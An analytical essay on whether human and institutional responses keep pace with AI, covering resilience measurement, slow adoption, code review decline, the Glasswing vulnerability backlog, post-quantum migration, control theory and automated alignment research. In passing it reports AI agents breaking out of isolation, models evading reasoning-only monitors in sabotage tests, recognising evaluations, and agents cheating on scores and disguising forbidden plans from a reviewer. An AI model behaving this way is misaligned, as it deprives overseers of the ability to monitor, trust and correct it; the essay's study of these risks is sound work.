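Bengio and colleagues call current efforts to make society resilient to AI "uneven and largely untested". Organisations have fairly mature procedures for responding to cyberattacks, but software that detects AI-generated content is at an early stage. There is little evidence about how well most measures work against AI.

Underfunding is part of the problem, because whoever pays for resilience receives only a small share of the benefit. The UK's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but that sum also covers other causes. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes a similar imbalance in ideas, with detailed plans for building and aligning advanced AI but hardly any for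 preparing society to absorb it.

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure a country's readiness using three groups of indicators. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is the ability to respond immediately after a shock, which might depend on stockpiles of medicine or how quickly organisations install security updates. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term changes, such as training more security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

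They tried the framework on Australia and found several weaknesses, including in its medical stockpiles and government cybersecurity. But they couldn't say whether the country was ready, because nobody has defined an adequate level of resilience and they had no scores from other countries to compare with Australia's. Much of the data was also out of date. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) later adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents and tested it on Microsoft's public documents. Such documents can show what a company promises, but not how well its safeguards work in an emergency.

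Both frameworks mostly measure resources and policies, but the lag premise is about time. A country can have plenty of security specialists and still need three years to change a law. To test the lag premise, researchers would also need to record when a capability appeared, when someone noticed the danger, and when an adequate response was working.

### Whether societies get better at adapting

People worried that change was outrunning them long before modern AI. In the 1960s the writer Alvin Toffler coined the term "future shock" for "the dizzying disorientation brought on by the premature arrival of the future". He expected accelerating change to leave most people increasingly disoriented and less able to deal rationally with the world.

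Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, replies in The Roots of Progress' *Do we get better or worse at adapting to change?* that Toffler's argument seems to treat people's speed of adaptation as fixed. Crawford thinks it rises with technology, because science helps people detect problems earlier and modern communications, transport and manufacturing make it easier to respond. Factory workers began to suffer from a disease of the jaw after white phosphorus matches were invented in 1830, but most countries didn't ban the material until 1912 or later. Radium paint, in use from about 1914, caused similar injuries and was gone by 1970 at the latest. The response took more than 80 years for white phosphorus and at most about 56 for radium paint.

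Fifty-six years is still a very long response time. Crawford also admits that he chose his examples from memory and may have favoured ones that fit his view. Several of them, such as the Irish potato famine and the 1918 influenza pandemic, concern natural disasters rather than new technology. The examples are good evidence that richer societies survive shocks better, but weaker evidence that those societies keep pace with inventions.

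His explanation is more convincing for some stages of adaptation than others. Instruments and computers help people notice and understand a problem, and factories help them carry out a solution, but it's less clear that technology helps people agree. In his best example, the ozone layer, chemists published their warning in 1974 and governments signed the treaty to protect it 13 years later, in 1987. AI may also be unusually hard to monitor, since Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

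Toffler and Crawford disagree less than they seem to. Toffler ended his essay by saying that the limits of human adaptation "have yet to be defined". Crawford accepts that change could speed up more than adaptation does, and argues only that this would reverse the historical trend.

### Slow uptake as protection

If people adopt AI slowly, they may have a long time to adapt to it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the world but remained tools under human control.

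Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing better AI methods, turning those methods into products, and adopting the products. Each step has its own speed limit, so a sudden jump in capability doesn't cause an equally sudden change in society. For example, a hospital might receive a much better diagnostic model this year, then spend years testing it, training doctors and settling who is liable for mistakes. Errors would come to light in a few hospitals before the model reached all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI as people delegate more tasks to it.

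Neither a fast-improving model nor a disappointing one settles whether this argument is right. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who found their thesis more convincing because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it.

By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were giving more weight to fast progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published by AI as Normal Technology, they and Rishi Bommasani call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and want researchers to study recursive self-improvement seriously. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society, but they don't regard existing institutions as good enough. For instance, they want to know whether clinical trials, which may delay the benefits of AI-designed drugs,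 could safely become faster.

Evidence on jobs fits their view so far. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, whose work had seemed vulnerable to automation. Simons and colleagues cite reports by three consulting firms that governance and organisation, rather than technology, stop companies from using agents more widely. There has been no mass unemployment, so how quickly workers and welfare systems could respond to it is still untested.

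### More code but few more finished products

A stricter test comes from software, where people have adopted AI unusually fast. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared how the two changed. They used the earlier year to avoid comparing adopters with people who were using AI without the researchers' knowledge.

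Demirer and colleagues found that developers who used all three generations of AI coding tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, recorded 180% more code changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and released 30% more software. In the four app marketplaces the study examined, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps did not.

They explain the shrinking gains by treating each stage of production as a combination of AI's output and human effort, which are poor substitutes for each other. More code is of limited use if the same number of people have to review, test and release it. The economists' measure of how easily one input can replace another is the elasticity of substitution, and they estimate it at 0.25. If both inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, the output of one stage is

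Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is what AI supplies, H is human effort, and all three quantities equal 1 before AI arrives. Doubling X raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited X raises it by only 26%, because human effort hasn't changed.

The study covers public code and consumer apps, but not software that companies build for their own use. Quartz adds that code can take months to reach a release and that autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025, so part of the gap may be due to a delay. Even so, the results support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that human work limits what society gets out of AI.

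Such a bottleneck protects people only while they keep it in place. His and his colleagues' company responded to overloaded reviewers partly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. In the formula, that amounts to replacing H with something that can grow as fast as X. Output would then rise much faster, and the human check would be gone. Competition gives companies a reason to make this change wherever reviewers slow them down.

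AI adoption has been fast in some places and slower in others. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* reports that AI's share of new code in the United States rose from 5% in 2022 to 29% in early 2025, while in China it was 12%. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90% in roughly a year. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. AI had spread faster than the personal computer, but probably fewer than 10% of people used it in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

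These figures count anyone who uses AI at all, and asking a chatbot for a recipe changes much less than letting an agent run a payroll. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept rapid growth in the first kind of use and still expect the second to take decades. The software company is harder for them to explain, because it moved from occasional use to having AI write most of its code in about a year. It may be exceptional, since software is easy to change and its managers were keen, but it shows that deep adoption can happen within months when an organisation wants it.

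### Danger from inside the laboratories

The main weakness of the slow-uptake argument is that some dangers don't depend on the public adopting AI. The July break-in at Hugging Face began in an OpenAI test, so slower sales to hospitals or banks would not have prevented it. A criminal with an AI system can attack a hospital that has never used one. A hospital that is slow to adopt AI may also be slow to adopt AI-based defences.

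AI companies also adopt AI much faster than other organizations do, judging by how quickly Claude's share of Anthropic's research has grown. If a dangerous capability appears inside these companies first, a small number of employees will have to respond, and they may have weeks rather than decades to do so.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) suggests that human checks on code are declining in this part of the industry too. It covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI had a formal review by someone other than the author, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically eight percentage points lower. Among people the paper classes as "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code.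 By June 2026, the comment rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes.

Public code may not reflect what happens on companies' private systems, where the most capable models are used. Fewer review comments could also mean that authors, or AI reviewers, catch more mistakes before a human reviewer sees the code. But comments on human-written code have declined too, as they would if reviewers were running out of time.

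Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have a partial answer. They doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, because expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier agents produced in their first tests. This is a reason to expect more time before internal models become dangerous. They also want more investment in monitoring and securing AI systems, so that people can prevent even misaligned systems from taking harmful actions. In calling for this, they concede that slow uptake isn't enough protection by itself.

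Like Chan and colleagues, Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to track how far AI is automating their own research. Each company has reasons to hold back, such as competition and the risk of attracting regulators. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest that the companies commit to this jointly or that governments arrange for them to share the information.

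## Repairing software and replacing encryption in time

In computer security, we can directly compare the speed of AI with the speed of the human response, because both are measured in days. A *vulnerability* is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the software's owners never intended, such as read other people's files. After someone finds one, the people who maintain the software have to confirm it and write a repair, called a patch, which everyone who runs the software then has to install. Until they do, attackers who learn to exploit the vulnerability can break in.

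According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), whoever finds a flaw usually keeps it secret for 90 days or, if the maintainers finish a patch early, until about 45 days after its release. This gives people time to install the patch before attackers can read about the flaw.

Defenders were often too slow even before AI became good at hacking. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to patch half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. Google's security company Mandiant found that attackers who exploited a flaw after its patch came out took five days on average to do so in 2023, down from 63 days in 2018–19. So a typical organisation could be exposed for about 50 days.

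If AI cut the attackers' five days to one, the exposure would grow only from 50 days to 54. A larger danger is that AI finds many more flaws and lets many more people exploit them. Anthropic says that models like its Claude Mythos Preview greatly reduce the time and cost of finding and exploiting flaws, but gives no figure in days. Defenders have more time to save, since installing patches twice as fast would save them about 27 days. But much of the delay comes from testing updates and finding a time to restart machines that people depend on, and a better model doesn't necessarily help with either.

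### The adaptation buffer

While only a few companies have a dangerous AI capability, everyone else has a chance to prepare for it. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period the *adaptation buffer*. It starts when people can clearly foresee that frontier models will have the capability and ends when models with that capability become widely available. If B is the length of the buffer and R is the response time, defenders are ready in time when

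R < B.

If hospitals need 18 months to replace their vulnerable systems, and criminals get an AI able to break into those systems after 12, the hospitals will finish six months too late.

The buffer ends because any fixed level of capability becomes cheaper to reach. Toner says it often takes only a couple of years before something that needed a world-class computing cluster can run on a laptop with a good gaming chip. To keep such a capability away from criminals for good, governments would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success. She prefers to delay its spread for a limited time to strengthen defences. Better forecasts also lengthen the buffer. If a company can tell in January that its April model will be good at hacking, defenders gain three months to prepare without anyone having to delay the model.

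Some people argue that defenders need only keep a better model than the attackers have. Toner thinks this works in some cases, but even if an AI company's best model could find the flaws in a hospital's machines, the hospital is no safer until someone looks for them and fixes them. She also warns that the buffer may be too short, because a new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking and leave defenders almost no time.

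### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic deliberately created an adaptation buffer on 7 April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join.

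By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

Open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, has been much harder to repair. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table compares the company's May figures, which Openwall (2026) reproduced on its security mailing list, with the November figures from Anthropic's *coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The last row is the difference between the two rows above it.

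| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. Many of the newer reports were still within the 90-day period in November, but the May reports weren't. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of the flaws reported by then still had no known patch more than five months later.

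Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, so this average presumably excludes the unpatched flaws. Several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

Many more possible flaws never reach the maintainers. By November, Claude models had flagged 37,966. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic says this human checking is the slowest step. To avoid the delay, the company sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without the firms' check, so the maintainers had to work out which ones were real.

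Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's figures. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. After almost five months, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, compared Anthropic's published records in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Anthropic's dashboard reported 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger listed only 202.

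Garrity also found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to only 51.3% of the same flaws. The backlog is probably less dangerous than Claude's ratings suggest, though maintainers still considered about half of those flaws serious. Maintainers had fixed 18 other flaws before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that somebody else had found them first. Attackers can find the same flaws, so keeping quiet about an unrepaired flaw offers only limited protection.

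Companies repaired their own code much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the customers owning the code, which let them change it without sending a report to a volunteer and waiting for a reply. AI can evidently speed up repairs as well as discoveries when one organisation controls the whole process. Neither count measures how many users had installed the patches.

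A comparable model from another company appeared within five months. On 1 September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold and would soon be available to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI at first limited the strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers, so the release did not immediately end the buffer.

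Open-weight models are harder to restrict because anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. The best of them trail the leading closed models by some months. If they take six months to match Mythos Preview at hacking, the buffer ended in early October; if they take nine, it will end in early January 2027. In June, intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said the timeline was "not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In an August letter covered in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare.

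The restricted release gave the makers of browsers and cloud services time to repair many serious flaws, but open-source maintainers did not get enough. At three patches a day, they would need about four years to clear November's backlog, even if Anthropic stopped sending reports.

### The deadlines for replacing encryption

Replacing encryption takes years. Browsers and websites use *public-key cryptography* to agree on secret keys, and software companies use it to sign updates so that computers can check that they are genuine. A large quantum computer could break the most common methods. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American standards, therefore published its first *post-quantum* standards in August 2024. Their methods use different mathematics, and researchers expect them to resist attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers.

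Governments and companies had already set dates for the switch before December 2026.

| Who has to switch | Date |
|---|---|
| US federal agencies, original deadline | 2035 |
| US federal agencies' most important systems, under a June 2026 order | End of 2030 for agreeing on keys, end of 2031 for digital signatures |
| Suppliers of new US national security equipment | From 1 January 2027 |
| British organisations | Plan by 2028, highest-priority systems by 2031, everything by 2035 |
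| Google | 2029 |

The June order is the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). The original federal deadline, the rule for new equipment and Google's target are in Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The British timetable is in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

Past replacements have been slow. In 2005 researchers showed that SHA-1, which computers used to check that documents and website certificates were genuine, was weaker than its designers intended. The main browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates 12 years later, in 2017, the same year researchers first broke it in practice. Researchers broke an older method, MD5, in 2004, but some systems still relied on it in 2012, when spies exploited its weakness to make their software look as though it came from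 Microsoft.

The original American deadline allowed 11 years from the publication of the NIST standards, about as long as browsers took to abandon SHA-1. The June order cut this to a little over six years for key agreement.

### The findings of December 2026

AI then gave governments a second reason to hurry. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

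Three days later, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) explained the two companies' part. While testing unreleased models in recent months, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The new NIST standards don't share these weaknesses. The companies told the US government promptly and are keeping their methods secret. They had planned to switch their own systems to these standards several years from now, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

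Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, expected only states to be able to exploit it and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC kept its existing deadlines, but Whitehouse stressed that they "aren't optional". The American and British advice differs less than it seems, because the two agencies were addressing different audiences. The NSA was addressing military and intelligence networks, while the NCSC was also addressing ordinary organisations, which it told to take "a measured approach".

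The announcement coincided with unrelated research from Anthropic, which on 30 November had published papers describing a theoretical quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new NIST standards. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, who helped assess the papers, told ITPro that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to carry out the attack. The papers therefore don't justify delaying the switch. But Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in the standards' mathematics over the long run, and organisations may one day have to replace their encryption again. Lyubashevsky advises them to build systems that let them change encryption methods easily.

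### Whether 2027 or 2030 is soon enough

The end of June 2027 is 207 days after the joint statement, and the end of 2030 is 1,487 days after it. Anthropic and OpenAI have had longer than 207 days because they knew about the weaknesses before they announced them. Their target is much faster than the SHA-1 replacement, but each company mainly has to change its own systems, whereas browsers had to wait for websites and certificate issuers worldwide.

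Parts of the internet have already switched to post-quantum encryption. Whitehouse said it protects about 70% of British internet traffic, little more than two years after NIST published its standards. People who use reputable online services and accept automatic updates get the new protection without doing anything else. A few large companies can therefore protect most web traffic, but the remaining systems will be harder to change. Some devices have the old method of checking signatures built into their hardware, so their owners may need to replace them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The NSA advises isolating and monitoring systems that can't be fixed immediately, CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports.

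Data that has to stay secret for many years needs protection much sooner. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can break the encryption. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem as an inequality. If data must stay secret for x years, the switch takes y years, and attackers can break the old encryption in z years, some secrets will leak when

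x + y > z.

For example, a hospital that finishes switching in four years may use the old encryption to send health records until then. If those records must stay private for 20 years, the old encryption has to remain unbroken for 24. A faster switch protects later records but not the ones somebody has already copied.

Nobody has published an estimate of z for the new weaknesses, and the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to produce one. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that others could find them soon. Anthropic and OpenAI both point out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research. Thieves might also steal the findings. Four years may be enough for a bank if Whitehouse is right that the attacks will stay out of reach of criminals, but an embassy should plan for an earlier date because it also has to defend against foreign governments.

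### Warning, remedy and coordination

Encryption was better prepared for AI than open-source software was, because people had already started replacing vulnerable methods to guard against quantum computers. Cryptographers had known since 1994 that a large quantum computer could break public-key methods, and NIST began looking for replacements in 2016. If AI had found the same weaknesses in 2016, nobody would have had a standard replacement to install. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), wrote in July that AI could hardly have become good at codebreaking at a better time.

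He was responding to another case in which AI helped defenders early. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. The result affected no system in use, so cryptographers could reconsider HAWK before anyone had to replace it.

Open-source maintainers also had a warning, and they know how to repair most software flaws. Their problem is that so many people have to act. Anthropic had sent reports to 680 projects by November, and after a project releases a patch, its users have to install it.

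Loss of control would give less warning than either case. An adaptation buffer protects the public from criminals because a company can withhold a dangerous model while others prepare. If the model itself is the danger, as in the Hugging Face break-in, withholding it from the public gives its developers no extra time. Only a forecast made before the model exists would give defenders a buffer. Toner excludes loss of control from her argument for this kind of adaptation, and says people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

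There is also no known remedy for faulty goals in a model that people could simply install. A maintainer can check a software patch by repeating the attack and seeing whether it fails. Developers can't check a repair to a model's goals as easily, because the model may recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts.

Coordination might be easier for AI, at least for a while, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. Far fewer people would have to adopt a working method of controlling them than have to install a typical security patch. But this advantage will shrink as equally dangerous models become cheaper to build, because anyone who can train or download one will also need to use the method.

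## When a slower response means losing control

In November 2026, open-source maintainers had more than 4,000 reported flaws with no known patch. They were far behind, but people could still switch off the affected software, isolate it or replace it. Anyone who argues that we will lose control because we respond more slowly than AI changes has to explain why being late would take away options like these.

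Sienicki and Sienicki treat the delay separately from G, their gap between what AI can do and what people can control. They write the delay as

τ_capability < τ_response,

where τ_capability is the typical interval between important changes to AI systems in use, and τ_response is people's response time. A company satisfies the inequality if it gives its AI agent new tools every month and needs three months to revise its safeguards.

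That doesn't show G is widening. If the safeguards keep the agent away from the company's payments altogether, they may already cover most of the new tools. The company can also hold each tool back until the safeguards are ready. Sienicki and Sienicki think repeated delay becomes worrying when companies deploy important changes before anyone can assess or limit their effects.

A widening gap also doesn't show that control is inadequate. In their scheme, control is inadequate only when G reaches a critical value, G_crit. If G starts at 2 and grows by 1 a year, and G_crit is 10, control is adequate for eight years. If G starts at 12 and shrinks by 1 a year, control is inadequate for the first two years even though people are catching up. There may be no single threshold, because one unguarded route can lead to disaster however well people guard the others.

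These numbers are invented, because neither quantity has an agreed scale. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that putting two unrelated indices on a 0-to-1 scale doesn't make them comparable.

### A rule that takes 18 months to write

Suppose a government needs 18 months to write a safety rule for AI agents, and designs it for the best models available when work begins. With METR's older doubling time of seven months, the length of task that models can complete grows about sixfold over those 18 months (2^(18/7) ≈ 6). With the newer doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows 32-fold (2⁵). If the best model could do 16-hour tasks at the start, then by the time the rule takes effect, the best model can do tasks of about 95 hours at the older rate or 512 hours at the newer one.

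Suppose the government starts on a new version as soon as it finishes the old one, and growth continues at the faster pace. The first version arrives 496 hours behind the best model. The second, written for 512-hour models, arrives when the best model can do 16,384-hour tasks, so it is 15,872 hours behind. The gap is much larger in hours, but it is five doublings both times. Nobody knows which scale better reflects the danger.

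The government could write the rule for future models. The rule would have to suit models 32 times beyond today's when it takes effect, and about 33,000 times beyond today's to last another three years. But nobody can design specific safeguards for a model if all they know is how many times beyond today's it will be.

But many rules don't have to be updated each time the models improve. A law could forbid developers to run an AI agent on their networks until outside testers have tried and failed to make it break out of its confinement. The same wording would suit a 16-hour model and a 512-hour model equally well. Limits on access can also last, because better reasoning alone doesn't give a system new permissions. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of an AI system that can read a database but has no permission to change it.

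A rule that applies at every level of capability still depends on tests that keep up with the models. Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for measuring how well AI can carry out cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reported in December that the test "was solved the first time we used it", in the institute's words. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. The simulated network had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company. The institute learned that the models were capable enough to solve the test, but it couldn't find their limit. A law requiring such a test could have stayed unchanged while the institute built a harder one.

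Access limits have different weaknesses. The system that can only read a database might mislead the people who use its reports, or pass instructions to software with wider permissions. Software also usually enforces the limit, and a good enough hacker may find a way around it, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did in July. Such a limit holds until some model has the particular skill needed to defeat it, rather than expiring at each doubling, so people need to know how close models are to that skill.

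### What people need to stay in control

Chin and colleagues define control in terms of setting and achieving goals, and list four things it requires. A health ministry's goal, for example, might be to keep hospitals working despite AI-assisted cyberattacks.

The ministry must be able to *set goals* and change them when they prove mistaken. It also needs a working *control loop*, in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do, acts, and then looks again. It needs *requisite variety*, a term from cybernetics for having enough different responses, strong and fast enough, to deal with whatever disturbs its plans. If attackers have ten ways into a hospital and the ministry can block only four, it lacks requisite variety. It also needs *goal alignment* among the people and systems that do the work, which is missing if, for example, a supplier hides break-ins to protect its reputation.

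A slow response mainly damages the loop and the variety. Chin and colleagues list out-of-date indicators as one way that sensing fails, and badly timed actions as one way that intervention fails. A ministry that counts attacks once a year will base its spending on last year's attacks. Late corrections can even make things worse. For example, someone using a shower that responds slowly may turn the heat up too far and get scalded.

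However, a slow loop can still control something that changes slowly. A legislature with an 18-month loop can't keep up with monthly changes in what models can do, but large data centres take years to build and don't move. The legislature could require each one to have a shutdown procedure that staff rehearse. This would give people a way to intervene without having to predict the next model's abilities.

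People can also lose control when they have plenty of time to respond. The ministry could receive attack reports every hour and still fail because its suppliers falsify them. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence can already cause people to lose some control, and that disruption alone can do this without any AI gaining control.

Human approval is one place where a control loop can break. Sienicki and Sienicki say a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a practical way to change the outcome. Without these, approval is largely a formality. More capable models can deprive reviewers of evidence as well as time. According to OpenAI's report on its GPT-6.2 models, quoted by ptd (2026) in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*, the models generally wrote out less of their reasoning and were harder to monitor than earlier models in ordinary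 tests. In some sabotage tests, they more often evaded monitors that read only their reasoning. They rarely evaded monitors that could see the whole record of what they wrote and did.

### The argument from speed

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) makes the most direct case that speed alone could cost people control. It compares the situation to stopping a car. The distance a car needs is

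d = vt + v²/(2a),

where v is its speed, t is the driver's reaction time and a is the deceleration from braking. At 30 metres a second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before touching the pedal. If a tree is lying across the road 40 metres ahead, even brakes that stop the car instantly won't help.

The argument is that AI may bring very rapid changes in AI itself, other technologies and society, while people need time to make choices that are better than random and to notice problems before they grow. Events could therefore move so fast that people hardly influence them, and a future that people don't influence is likely to be bad by human standards. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on one way this could happen. If highly capable AI agents follow soon after the first serious warning, researchers and governments have little time to act on what they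 learned from it. The government with the 18-month rule would need the warning at least 18 months before those agents arrive.

AI Impacts lists several objections to the argument from speed. It's unclear that AI will speed up change much more than other technologies have, and the same argument would have raised alarm about many of them. It's also unclear that civilisation survives because people steer it deliberately. The last objection has some force, since nobody directed the world's adjustment to electricity. But millions of people adjusted at their own pace, with time to see what went wrong in the next town, and the argument from speed is that we could lose that time as well as the ability to steer deliberately.

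The comparison with a car also suggests what people can do about slower responses. The driver can slow down, which the no-slowing premise rules out for AI. The driver can keep a longer distance from the car in front, much as an adaptation buffer gives hospitals time to prepare. Or the car can brake by itself, which corresponds to AI Impacts' strongest objection, that AI will probably speed up the detection of risks and the response to them, as well as the risks themselves. Automatic brakes react much faster than people do, but only to obstacles they can recognise.

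### AI agents that fix misbehaving models

An experiment at Anthropic shows how fast the response can become when a computer can check the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief).

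For each behaviour, a group of agents surveyed the research literature. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, got a score and tried again. The agents could read each other's results, but they weren't allowed to train the model to copy a stronger model.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

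closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that behaves well in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the improvements on each behaviour's three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

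For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The bad behaviour became less common but didn't disappear. In two runs on sycophancy, for instance, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, for ideas and gave each up to eight hours. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while each winning AI method was the best of about 150. The result mostly shows the value of being able to try 150 things cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The agents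 did no better or worse when they started from a human idea.

In another part of the study, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found training data that brought the early version's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65%. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%. If each generation of models could do this for the next, part of the safety work on a new model would take days. But the audit covered only the ten behaviours, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

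Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of this cheating produced a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and one that tried harder might have succeeded.

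Chen and colleagues themselves warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try many methods because each took half an hour to train. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each trial took three days, five agents would need 90 days to try 150 methods.

### Judging whether a safety plan is sound

Many questions about AI safety have no score to show whether an answer is right. For example, a developer may have to decide now whether to rely on a plan for controlling a model that doesn't exist yet. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, say that many tasks people hope AI will do to reduce its own risks lack practical feedback from experiments. These tasks require the kind of argument found in philosophy, where a weak step can go unnoticed for a long time.

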